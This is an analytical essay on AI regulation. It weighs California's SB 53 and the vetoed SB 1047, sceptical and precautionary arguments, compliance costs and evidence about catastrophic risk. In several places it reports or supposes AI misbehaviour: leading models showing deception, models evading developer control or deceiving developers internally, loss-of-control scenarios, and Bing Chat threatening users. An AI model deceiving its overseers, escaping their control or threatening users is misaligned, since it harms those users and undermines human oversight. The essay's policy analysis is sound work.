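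The Stanford Encyclopedia puts the probability that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life at about 50%. Nobody would call that harm speculative, yet the figure is for smokers as a group, and we can't tell from it what will happen to any one of them. A harm can therefore be present, measurable and large, but very hard to prove in a particular person's case.

With chatbots the difficulty is nearly the reverse, because there is an identifiable victim, such as the California teenager whose family is suing OpenAI, but there may be no good statistics, and it is hard to know what the person would have done without the chatbot. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* includes self-harm among the outcomes that are especially difficult to quantify, and shows that the probability depends on what one counts as the event. Suppose a chatbot does serious harm in one conversation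 in ten million. The risk to a single user on a single evening is negligible, but a company that hosts 100 million conversations a day should expect ten such cases daily. A company and a regulator could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the harm is improbable.

A biological attack requires someone who wants to kill many people, a model that gives that person help they couldn't easily get elsewhere, safeguards that fail, and success in producing the biological agent and releasing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, states that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. That is real evidence for one of these conditions, but it was still hard to tell how much the need for materials and equipment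 would hold an attacker back. Researchers can study each condition, but nobody can turn the evidence into a reliable probability of an attack.

The agent case covers the widest range of outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of catastrophe, accept that leading models have already shown some deception. A full loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, is far more serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, concluded that the systems of that time could not pose such a risk but were improving in relevant abilities. A critic can reasonably say that the catastrophic outcome rests on many assumptions, but the smaller failures do not, and they are evidence about some of the steps that could lead to a loss of control.

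### How SB 53 defines catastrophic risk

SB 53 covers much less than the end of humanity. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. It must come from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of these things:

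- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act's definition also excludes danger from information that anyone could find in much the same form without a general-purpose model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

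The single-incident rule leaves out two of the four cases above. A hiring tool could treat thousands of applicants unfairly, or a chatbot could contribute to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations, and neither would meet the definition. The law addresses sudden disasters, so other laws must address harms that build up one person at a time, however many people they affect.

The legislature did not define "foreseeable" or "material". The EU's draft AI law covered "known and foreseeable" risks and did not define either word. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* proposes that a risk is known if the harm has happened before or is certain to happen. On that definition, "foreseeable" has to include some harms that have never happened, because otherwise it would add nothing to "known".

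On that reading, a risk can meet California's definition and still be speculative, in the sense of being unprecedented or unquantified. It can be unquantified because the Act sets no minimum probability and lets large developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

California's definition holds up better against the complaint about assumptions. A developer can't foresee a harm without some account of how it would happen, and the listed types of conduct limit what that account can be. The size of the disaster also matters, because arguments about human extinction usually require a model powerful enough to overcome every defence, while a cyberattack that seriously injures 51 hospital patients requires much less capability. A catastrophe in California's sense therefore doesn't depend on many of the assumptions that Bareis and colleagues examined.

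The word "material" rules out trivial risks but not improbable ones, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of mass casualties could well be material. New York's bill was stricter as first proposed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. California's legislators chose not to include that requirement.

The definition excludes negligible and purely fanciful risks, but it can't show that any existing model poses a risk that meets it. A critic can accept the definition and still say that no model yet does. Large developers have to publish a safety framework whether or not their models turn out to be dangerous.

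### The words that the draft order quotes

The drafters said that California's law rested on the suspicion that AI might "pose significant catastrophic risk". They quoted those words without giving a source. The words appear only in finding (n), one of the findings at the start of the Act where the legislature gives its reasons. It says that "in the future" other models, from smaller companies or behind the frontier, may pose such a risk, "and additional legislation may be needed at that time".

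The drafters therefore quoted a sentence about a danger that the legislature had mostly left for later, and presented it as the basis of the law. The California Legislature gave its actual reasons in other findings. In finding (j), it says there is "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", and names hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. In finding (o), it points to recent advances in what models can do, and cites testimony at legislative hearings and a report the governor had commissioned.

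Those findings are also cautious, which makes the misquotation less important. The legislature wrote of "potential" catastrophic risk and did not claim that a catastrophe had happened or was likely. A drafter who quoted finding (j) could still have called the risk unprecedented and unquantified. But calling it "purely speculative" would have been harder to defend alongside finding (o), where the legislature identifies the evidence it relied on.

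### Why the probability decides so much

An invented example shows how much can depend on a number that nobody agrees on. Suppose that one kind of AI harm costs a state's residents $50 million every year, with certainty. A second kind would cost $100 billion if it happened, but its yearly probability is in dispute. The expected yearly loss from the second is that probability multiplied by $100 billion:

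| Yearly probability of the $100 billion loss | Expected yearly loss | Compared with the certain $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | One-fifth as large |
| 1 in 2,000 | $50 million | Equal |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | 20 times as large |

Two legislators could agree on how bad each harm would be and still rank the harms in opposite orders if they disagreed about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The highest probability in the table is 100 times the lowest, and forecasts of AI catastrophe can differ by at least that much. Even ten years without a disaster would be weak evidence for the lower probability. The chance of getting through those years safely would be about 90% if the annual probability were 1 in 100, and 99.9% if it were 1 in 10,000.

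Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation because they think probabilities with so little evidence behind them should not be used in cost-benefit analysis, particularly when a policy's effects are also uncertain. They have a point about false precision, because a legislature that wrote "1 in 2,000" into its findings would be making the number up. But the arithmetic is still useful for showing what a ranking assumes. Anyone who ranks the certain harm first on expected cost is assuming that the disaster's yearly probability is below 1 in 2,000.

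Probability and severity can also be combined in ways other than multiplication. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* finds that ambiguity about how to combine them can change the result more than ambiguity about either one. Some people would give extra weight to a disaster from which a state could not recover, while others would do so for people whom AI is certain to hurt this year.

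The larger risk also does not automatically deserve the first law, because priority depends on how much each law would reduce the harm. Suppose one law would halve the certain harm, saving $25 million a year, and another would cut the probability of the disaster by a tenth. If the two laws cost the same, the second is better only if the disaster's yearly probability is above 1 in 400.

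## The case for regulating only demonstrated harms

A legislature that cannot agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe could set the question aside and pass laws only against harms that AI has already caused. People who favour this approach make five main claims:

- Legislators who act without evidence regulate the wrong things.
- Compliance is expensive, and small companies suffer most.
- Laws on fraud, negligence and discrimination already cover the misuse of AI, so the law should govern how people use models and leave their development alone.
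- Large AI companies benefit when people fear a catastrophe.
- Attention to distant dangers comes at the expense of people whom AI is harming now.

Few people make all five claims, and some who make one of them reject the conclusion. California's governor demanded evidence when he vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024, but he also wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. Many critics who worry about distraction want much stricter AI laws than the Trump administration would accept.

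### The veto of SB 1047

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of very large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Developers would also have had to be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

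Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model handled sensitive data or critical decisions, so a large model would have had to meet strict standards even when it did something trivial.

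SB 1047 covered too little if small models can be dangerous, and too much if large models mostly do harmless work. Both could be true, and legislators who did not know where the danger lay might be expected to make both mistakes. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, thought Governor Newsom was contradicting himself, and complained in a California State Senate press release that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener also rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, on the grounds that leading AI researchers had helped to write it.

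Newsom did not ask for proof of harm in his veto, although it is often cited as a victory for the evidence-first position. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He was willing to regulate in California alone, provided the law rested on "empirical evidence and science". He wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of what AI systems can do and where their abilities are heading. Such a study can support a law before anyone has been hurt.

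Newsom then commissioned a report from a group that included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li had criticised SB 1047. The resulting California Report on Frontier AI Policy first outlined the "trust but verify" approach that SB 53 follows, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. Newsom's demand for evidence therefore led to another law against catastrophic risk, though a milder one. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that SB 53 has no "kill switch" requirement.

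SB 53 has one of the faults that Newsom found in SB 1047. It selects models by the computing power used to train them, so a small but dangerous model would escape it. The fault does less harm in SB 53 because the law mainly requires companies to publish documents.

Critics can also accept that the risk is real but doubt the remedy. SB 53 relies on safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of these frameworks uncertain. They give less attention to some risks, such as unlawful surveillance, than to others. Unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, they typically set no numerical limit on the risk a company may take. Few outsiders have checked whether companies follow them. California therefore required companies to write and follow plans without good evidence that such plans prevent disasters.

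According to the report, that evidence is lacking partly because little information is public and no standard external audit exists. A disclosure law addresses at least the first problem. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

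The claim that legislators regulate the wrong things is much stronger against more ambitious proposals. Some campaigners want to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors. Lorica (2026) asks what such a ban would prohibit in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. A company might use a coding agent to speed up its training software, or let the agent run experiments and pick the best results. Lorica, who considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low, doubts that a ban could be enforced until someone defines which of these activities counts as recursive self-improvement.

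Legislators can also misjudge how to reduce a well-established harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor warn against labelling whole fields, such as hiring or insurance, as high-risk. A personnel department may use one program to decide which applicants to reject and another to convert scanned forms into text. Colorado's 2024 Act was organised around such fields. It dealt with discrimination, a harm that courts have recognised for decades, yet the state replaced the Act before it took effect.

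The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, has criticised Newsom by his own standard on similar grounds. In 2026 he signed an order directing state agencies to develop certifications for AI companies that want state contracts. The companies would have to describe their policies on matters such as "harmful bias" and "human autonomy", which the order does not define. R Street objects that the order makes the same demands of software that summarises meeting notes as of software for predictive policing. Most of the harms on Newsom's list are present ones, so the objection is to badly designed rules, and it applies to present and future harms alike.

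### What compliance costs

Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), makes the cost argument on behalf of start-ups. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law, while a start-up cannot. If only a few large companies can afford to develop models, customers will have less choice. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups and would gain if they faced fewer rules. This financial interest does not make the argument wrong, but Perault gives no figures for the costs.

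SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of what companies have spent complying with it. The available figures are forecasts, and most concern other rules. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, collected official estimates for two sets of California privacy rules and for a reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. He also asked three language models to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours of work.

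| Rule | Who would have to comply | Official estimate for the first year, per company | Language models' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: risk assessments for some uses of personal data | 13,082 to 52,326 businesses | 120 hours, or $6,768 | 90 to 580 hours |
| California: notices and opt-outs for automated decisions | 13,082 to 52,326 businesses | 240 to 360 hours, or $21,874 to $32,810 | 80 to 730 hours |
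| Federal proposal: quarterly reports by developers of advanced AI | At most 15 companies | 333 hours | 280 to 1,140 hours |

The official estimates may well be too low. They assume companies do the work with their own staff, and Rinehart calculates that the risk assessment would cost $17,760 at a consultant's rate. Three industry groups told the Commerce Department that its figure was a serious underestimate, and the chief executive of a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. But official forecasts can err in either direction. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed 200 such forecasts in 2018, it found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

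The language models' estimates do not settle the matter, since the highest estimate for the federal rule is four times the lowest. The models were playing compliance officers without any experience of filing reports, and Rinehart himself calls all the estimates "heroic". A later article from the same institute, AEI (2025), also relied on forecasts rather than measured costs. It used four language models to estimate that another California bill on automated decisions would cost individual firms between $2 million and $6 million over a decade.

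Rinehart's totals for the whole economy need even more caution. He estimates that the automated-decision rules will cost $18 billion to $28 billion over ten years. The official figures he quotes are $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year, which total $2 billion to $3.1 billion over a decade. He also discounts future costs, which should make his total smaller than that. His figures therefore look about nine times too large.

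The cost of SB 53 can be given a rough upper bound because the federal proposal also required quarterly reports from frontier developers. The payments executive's highest figure, $815,500 a year, would be 0.16% of the revenue of a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold. SB 53 requires more than quarterly reports, so the true cost could be higher, and lawyers disagree about how much new work it involves. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers meet the duty to publish transparency reports if they already publish the required information in a model's documentation. The law firm ZwillGen warns that companies may have to overhaul their existing policies, partly because a misleading statement in them can now lead to civil liability.

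SB 53's heavier duties and its penalties do not apply to start-ups, so Perault's worry about small companies fits California's automated-decision rules far better, since those could reach tens of thousands of businesses. The cost argument is therefore awkward for people who want to regulate present harms first. AI is already causing those harms in thousands of ordinary workplaces, and a law that prevents them has to cover all of those employers, while a law about frontier models covers a handful of rich companies.

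### Regulating uses instead of models

Perault's main argument, which does not depend on costs, is that the law should punish people who use AI to cause harm rather than tell developers how to build it. If someone attacks another person with a hammer, he writes, the law punishes the attacker and does not tell manufacturers how to make hammers. Congress likewise helped the early internet grow without regulating its underlying protocols, and people who broke the law online were still liable. Fraud, unfair business practices and civil rights violations are illegal whether or not they involve AI. He concedes that prosecutors may need technical training and that agencies may need to share information. He would also accept new laws against risks for which there is evidence, if the benefits outweighed the costs. The firm gave the federal government similar advice in its recommendations for the national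 AI action plan, under the heading "Regulate harms, not AI model development" (a16z).

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, goes further. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on regulating transformative AI, summarises his position as "permissionless innovation", in which companies can try out a technology without asking the state first. The essay says this approach would limit the government to enforcing existing laws and helping industry regulate itself through "soft law", such as voluntary standards. In a 2023 R Street study, Thierer credits professional and non-governmental bodies with developing ethical norms for algorithms and drawing attention to their risks. Wiener objected in his statement on the veto that nobody can enforce a voluntary commitment. SB 53 is a compromise between the two positions, because companies still write their own commitments but the state can penalise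 a large developer for breaking them.

Existing law can more easily hold liable the person who misuses a model than the company that made it, as discrimination claims show. A careless developer can be liable for negligence, but the victim has to show that the carelessness caused the injury. This is hard for a woman in the earlier hiring example, because the bias is visible only in the statistics. The White House's March 2026 framework would also shield developers from state penalties for other people's misuse.

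The comparison with hammers also leaves out products that governments regulate during manufacture, such as aircraft, the example Lawfare gives. The Federal Aviation Administration approves a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and separate rules cover who may fly it and how airlines maintain it. The law against murder does not make those rules unnecessary. The question is whether a frontier model is more like a hammer or an aircraft, and Perault's history of internet protocols does not settle it.

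A rule about uses can also fail to cover harm that happens before a model has customers. For example, a model could deceive its own developer during internal work without anyone outside the company misusing it. Regulators could count the developer's own work as a "use", but that would mostly erase the distinction between use and development.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" (Knight Institute, April 2025) makes the most careful case for focusing regulation on how AI is used. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology that may transform society, but only as fast as organisations can change how they work. They expect people to test AI systems on small tasks before trusting them with important ones, and to keep control of consequential decisions. They contrast this with the view that a superintelligent AI will soon escape human control.

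Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model has too little context to tell whether a request is malicious. A criminal who wants to trick a company's employee might collect the employee's public posts, have a model write a persuasive email based on them, and use any password he obtains to break into an account. His request to the model looks just like one from a marketing department. If the developer trained the model to refuse such requests, it would frustrate honest customers, but otherwise the model would sometimes help a criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, for instance in email filters, browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would concentrate defences on the purchase of dangerous materials and equipment.

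They also object to acting on risks that the public disagrees about. They argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think this is why many scholars with no commercial interest opposed SB 1047. The principle is attractive, but it needs a limit, because reasonable people also disagree about how to measure algorithmic discrimination, and a state that waited for them to agree would have few AI laws of any kind.

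They recommend "resilience", which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They oppose "nonproliferation", which means trying to keep powerful AI in few hands, for instance by licensing developers or banning the publication of model weights. But the measures they consider worth taking whichever view of AI is correct include transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers, which largely make up SB 53. They say that regulators are right to emphasise use over development, but they make an exception for transparency rules. The best-known academic sceptics of AI catastrophe therefore argue strongly against licensing while also providing a good argument for most of what California enacted.

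They are also more open than Perault about the problems with acting after harm has occurred. They write that social media regulators were slow to act partly because it is hard to show that a feed caused a particular harm. It is much easier to show that faulty brakes caused a car crash. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Liability works poorly for the second group, so their case for governing uses of AI depends on regulators collecting evidence early.

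Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their position and made some concessions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but not of safety. In it, they concede that slow adoption offers no protection from misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They write that schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences will be "at real risk" from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

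In that essay they allow some precaution, but ask for a stronger justification when a government acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. SB 53 is a mild intervention by this test. It is based on a prediction and burdens developers, but a legislature passed it in the ordinary way, and it does not stop anyone from releasing a model. A licensing scheme would need far more evidence to justify it.

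Their practical objection to restrictions is that rivals can copy the most capable models within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would therefore have to go on adding controls, perhaps on published weights, then on access through the internet, then on the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop. This is a fair question, and events have made it more pressing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California unveiled proposals in November 2026 including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. Someone who opposed SB 53 as the first step towards heavier controls could point to these proposals. A supporter would answer that AI systems have also become much more capable since SB 53 passed.

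In the same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published the latest statement of the view, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They announced a research organisation that will study, among other things, progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and want early warning of the consequences. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers by AI agents. The three researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. They still expect human institutions to slow AI's effects, and want resilience to become central to policy because it is the most neglected defence.

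The weak point in Kapoor and Narayanan's case is that resilience requires funding, which they admit the federal government has not provided. They blame this on years of accumulated procedure and veto points. Even on transparency and auditing, where they and their opponents agree, they had seen no concrete federal action when they wrote. A state legislator could accept their whole theory and still vote for SB 53, on the grounds that the better alternative is not available.

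Their argument is even less useful to opponents of laws like Colorado's. In a review in the online journal Jotwell, a legal scholar notes that the argument does not extend to laws on the "here-and-now harms" of AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that if AI is a normal technology, entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance and rising inequality matter far more than catastrophe.

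### Who gains from fear

Vance suspected that safety rules protect large companies from competition, and the draft order reflects the same suspicion. Writers on the left distrust these companies for a different reason. An essay in The Wire Science says that the people who build and sell AI are leading the calls to worry about its existential risk. One explanation it offers is that warning about a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice than dealing with the harm their products already do.

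Neither suspicion is absurd, but they imply different behavior. Companies that want rules to keep out competitors should lobby for expensive safety laws, while companies that only want to change the subject should talk about catastrophe and oppose any law that would cost them money.

The fight over SB 1047 fits the first prediction badly. Much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill, according to a Los Angeles Times headline, and Axios reported that Google thanked Newsom for the veto. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Meta's chief AI scientist among the critics. Incumbents that expected the bill to protect them would have had little reason to fight it. Their opposition does not rule out capture, since a company can oppose a strict bill and then welcome a weak one to head off something worse, but it makes it hard to describe the whole campaign for frontier safety laws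 as the incumbents' project.

A safety law helps incumbents only if it costs their rivals more than it costs them. Licences could easily do that, because a large company could spread the cost of an application over billions of dollars in sales, while a newcomer would have to pay before it had sold anything. Narayanan and Kapoor add that market concentration is dangerous whatever anyone's motives. If most products rely on a few models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. But a company seeking a monopoly would be unlikely to ask for SB 53's revenue threshold, because it spares smaller rivals.

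The same argument about motives applies to the other side. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, presents itself as the defender of "Little Tech", but its podcast notes mention a joint statement on AI policy with the chief executive and president of Microsoft, one of the world's largest software companies (a16z). Both companies had reasons to cooperate on policy for AI start-ups. Their interests and those of a laboratory that warns of catastrophe are worth knowing about, but a legislator cannot use them to determine whether a model will help someone attack a hospital.

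### Whether distant risks crowd out present harms

The Wire Science essay belongs to a broader school of AI ethics, whose members study discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers. They and the federal government both complain about speculative fears of catastrophe, but the ethicists want attention returned to present harms so that governments will regulate them more strictly. The administration went to court against Colorado's attempt to do that, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center defended the states' right to try.

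| | New rules on present harms | New rules on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI-ethics critics | Yes, and strict ones | Should not distract from present harms |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes, aimed at uses of AI | Disclosure and incident reports, but no licences |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Enforce existing law first | None on the development of models |
| Trump administration | Opposes Colorado's approach, but promised to spare laws on fraud and child safety | No state rules on development |

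The claim about distraction can be tested, at least in part. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the analysis with the most striking result. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, and others read about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how concerned they were about different dangers.

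Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias or misinformation, so their concern was not a fixed quantity. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms than about existential ones. Hoes does not seem to have been hoping to vindicate those who warn of catastrophe, since she refers to existential risk as "sci-fi doom" in a post that *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes.

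A separate study supports the same conclusion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and found that public concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They write that campaigns focused on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. If talk of extinction barely moves the public, it is unlikely to be drawing much attention away from other issues.

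But the critics' complaint is mainly about governments, companies and research funders, and a survey experiment provides little evidence about them. A participant can tick "very concerned" beside every danger on the list, but a legislature has limited hearing days and staff to draft bills, so it might drop a bill on hiring software to make room for one on frontier models even if every member cared about both. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, which may differ from the effect of years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes was careful to say only that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

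Legislatures' actions are more direct evidence, and they give little support to the claim that debate over catastrophic risk displaces action on present harms. In 2024, at the height of the argument over SB 1047, 22 states acted against AI-generated sexual images of children or other sexual images made without consent, and 17 passed rules on AI in political advertising, according to a count cited by Fu and Phillips-Robins. In the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks". Utah's bill would have covered both child safety and catastrophic risk. Some displacement remains possible, because nobody can count the bills that legislators might have written without the catastrophe debate. Colorado did retreat from its rules on discrimination in 2026, but under pressure from industry and a lawsuit.

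## The case for acting before harm occurs

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed with its supporters that California could not wait for a catastrophe. The case for that view has five premises:

- Some harms are beyond repair or compensation, so a lawsuit afterwards comes too late.
- Evidence of danger arrives late, and the companies that build the models hold most of it.
- Laws that make companies disclose what they know produce the evidence that sceptics ask for.
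- Legislatures move more slowly than the technology.
- Governments already regulate other dangerous things before a disaster.

These premises do not all support the same law. If some harms cannot be repaired, a state should want to prevent them, but a disclosure requirement alone does not prevent them. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so defending it requires much less of the argument than defending licences or bans.

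### Harms that money cannot repair

Negligence law compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful, because they may have to pay for the harm they cause. Both functions weaken when a loss exceeds what the company that caused it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion could spend $20 million a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would save society $100 million a year in expected losses. But no court could take more than $5 billion from the developer, so its own expected losses would fall by only $5 million a year. If it cared only about money, it would not buy the precaution, because the precaution costs four times what the developer would save.

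The largest technology companies are worth far more than that, and a state could require smaller ones to carry insurance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned around the time of his veto, suggests that encouraging insurance might push companies to give public safety more weight. But insurers would have to set premiums with as little data on AI disasters as legislatures have.

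Victims may also struggle to show who is responsible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, because responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed it and the user. Lawyers may find it hard to trace an injury to a particular design choice when most information about how companies manage risk is private.

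Irreversibility alone is not enough to justify acting early, though. Every accidental death is irreversible, but nobody thinks this justifies banning ladders. Ladder accidents are small and frequent, so manufacturers and courts learn from them and ladders improve. The argument for acting early is much stronger where the first accident could be enormous, because nobody would have smaller accidents to learn from first.

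Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the limits of lawsuits with the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, wrote a self-copying program meant only to count the machines on the internet. He lost control of it, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. A court convicted him under a 1986 computer crime law, but punishing him did not fix the weaknesses the worm had exploited. Researchers had long warned of such weaknesses. By the time the internet became a commercial network, its insecure design was very hard to change.

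Perault, of Andreessen Horowitz, draws the opposite lesson from the same history, because the internet flourished while Congress left its protocols alone. Bommasani and colleagues do not show that early rules would have made the internet more secure rather than smaller. Their figures add little support, since they write that the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually" but also that consumers lose 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which even at the lower end would be more than $200 billion a year.

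### Evidence that arrives late

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the second premise by its usual name, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, told a reporter at its February launch that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

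The dilemma that supporters of early action often cite does not favour acting early over waiting. It describes both mistakes without ranking them, and the report recommends no policy. To justify a law, a legislator also needs either a reason to think that waiting is the worse mistake or a way to act that does little harm if the danger turns out to be small.

The claim that developers hold most of the evidence is easier to establish. A developer knows what data it used, what went wrong during training and how the model performed in internal tests. It may also be using models more capable than any it has released. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A 2024 index scored 14 major developers on how much they told the public. Bommasani and colleagues report average scores of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15%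 for disclosing the effects of their models once in use.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) adds that the public evidence is skewed as well as thin. Its first example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft AI assistant that launched in February 2023 and sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published an account of the technical and managerial decisions behind them, so other developers could not learn from the episode.

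A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. A shuttle with a 10% chance of disaster on every launch would still have a 39% chance of surviving nine launches, so nine safe flights were weak evidence that Challenger was safe. For the same reason, a few years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence that AI is safe.

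Casper and colleagues also observe that some harms are much easier to measure than others. Developers can train a language model not to insult a demographic group, for example, but it may still associate the group with unflattering words. If governments regulate only demonstrated harms, opponents can always say that the demonstration is inadequate. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, dismissed action on AI discrimination as a solution to a problem that "really doesn't exist", and said there had been no "massive evidence" of it. The standard of proof that sceptics apply to catastrophic risks can therefore also block laws against discrimination, which most people would call a present harm.

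Tobacco is the standard historical warning. Studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but in public they stressed uncertainty and funded organisations that called for more studies. Bommasani and colleagues give a similar example from the oil industry. Exxon's researchers forecast global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly treated such forecasts as speculative.

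Casper and colleagues present the parallel as a quiz. They print a passage from a 2024 letter by members of Congress against SB 1047 beside tobacco testimony from 1965 and a paper against climate action from 1990, and ask readers to guess which is which. The passages sound alike, but people who say "we need more evidence" are sometimes right, and the tobacco case differs from AI in an important way. Cigarettes were already killing people, and the companies hid it. Nobody has shown that AI developers are hiding evidence of a coming catastrophe, and several of them often talk about the possibility of one. Bommasani and colleagues themselves warn readers not to assume that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives. The tobacco case does show that a government shouldn't depend on an industry to volunteer what it knows.

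### A duty to report and a duty to prevent

A law can require a company to report what it knows to the public or an official, or to prevent harm by changing its product or keeping it off the market. New York's original bill would have imposed a duty to prevent harm by banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Colorado's 2024 Act also imposed such a duty by requiring reasonable care against discrimination. SB 53 mostly imposes duties to report, although a large developer must also keep the safety promises it writes for itself.

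Casper and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They call rules about what developers may do with AI "substantive" regulation and rules about how developers go about it "process" regulation. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, because a legislator who does not know which models are dangerous may ban the wrong ones. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because a government gains more from requiring companies to disclose information when it knows less.

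Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should not depart from existing regulation until they understand AI's "marginal risk", the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Bommasani and colleagues also want policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk. To measure it for biological weapons, for example, researchers need to know how much more a model helps a novice than a search engine does, and how often the model's safeguards fail. Developers have much of this information, so if Casado's test is right, governments have a reason to require developers to share it.

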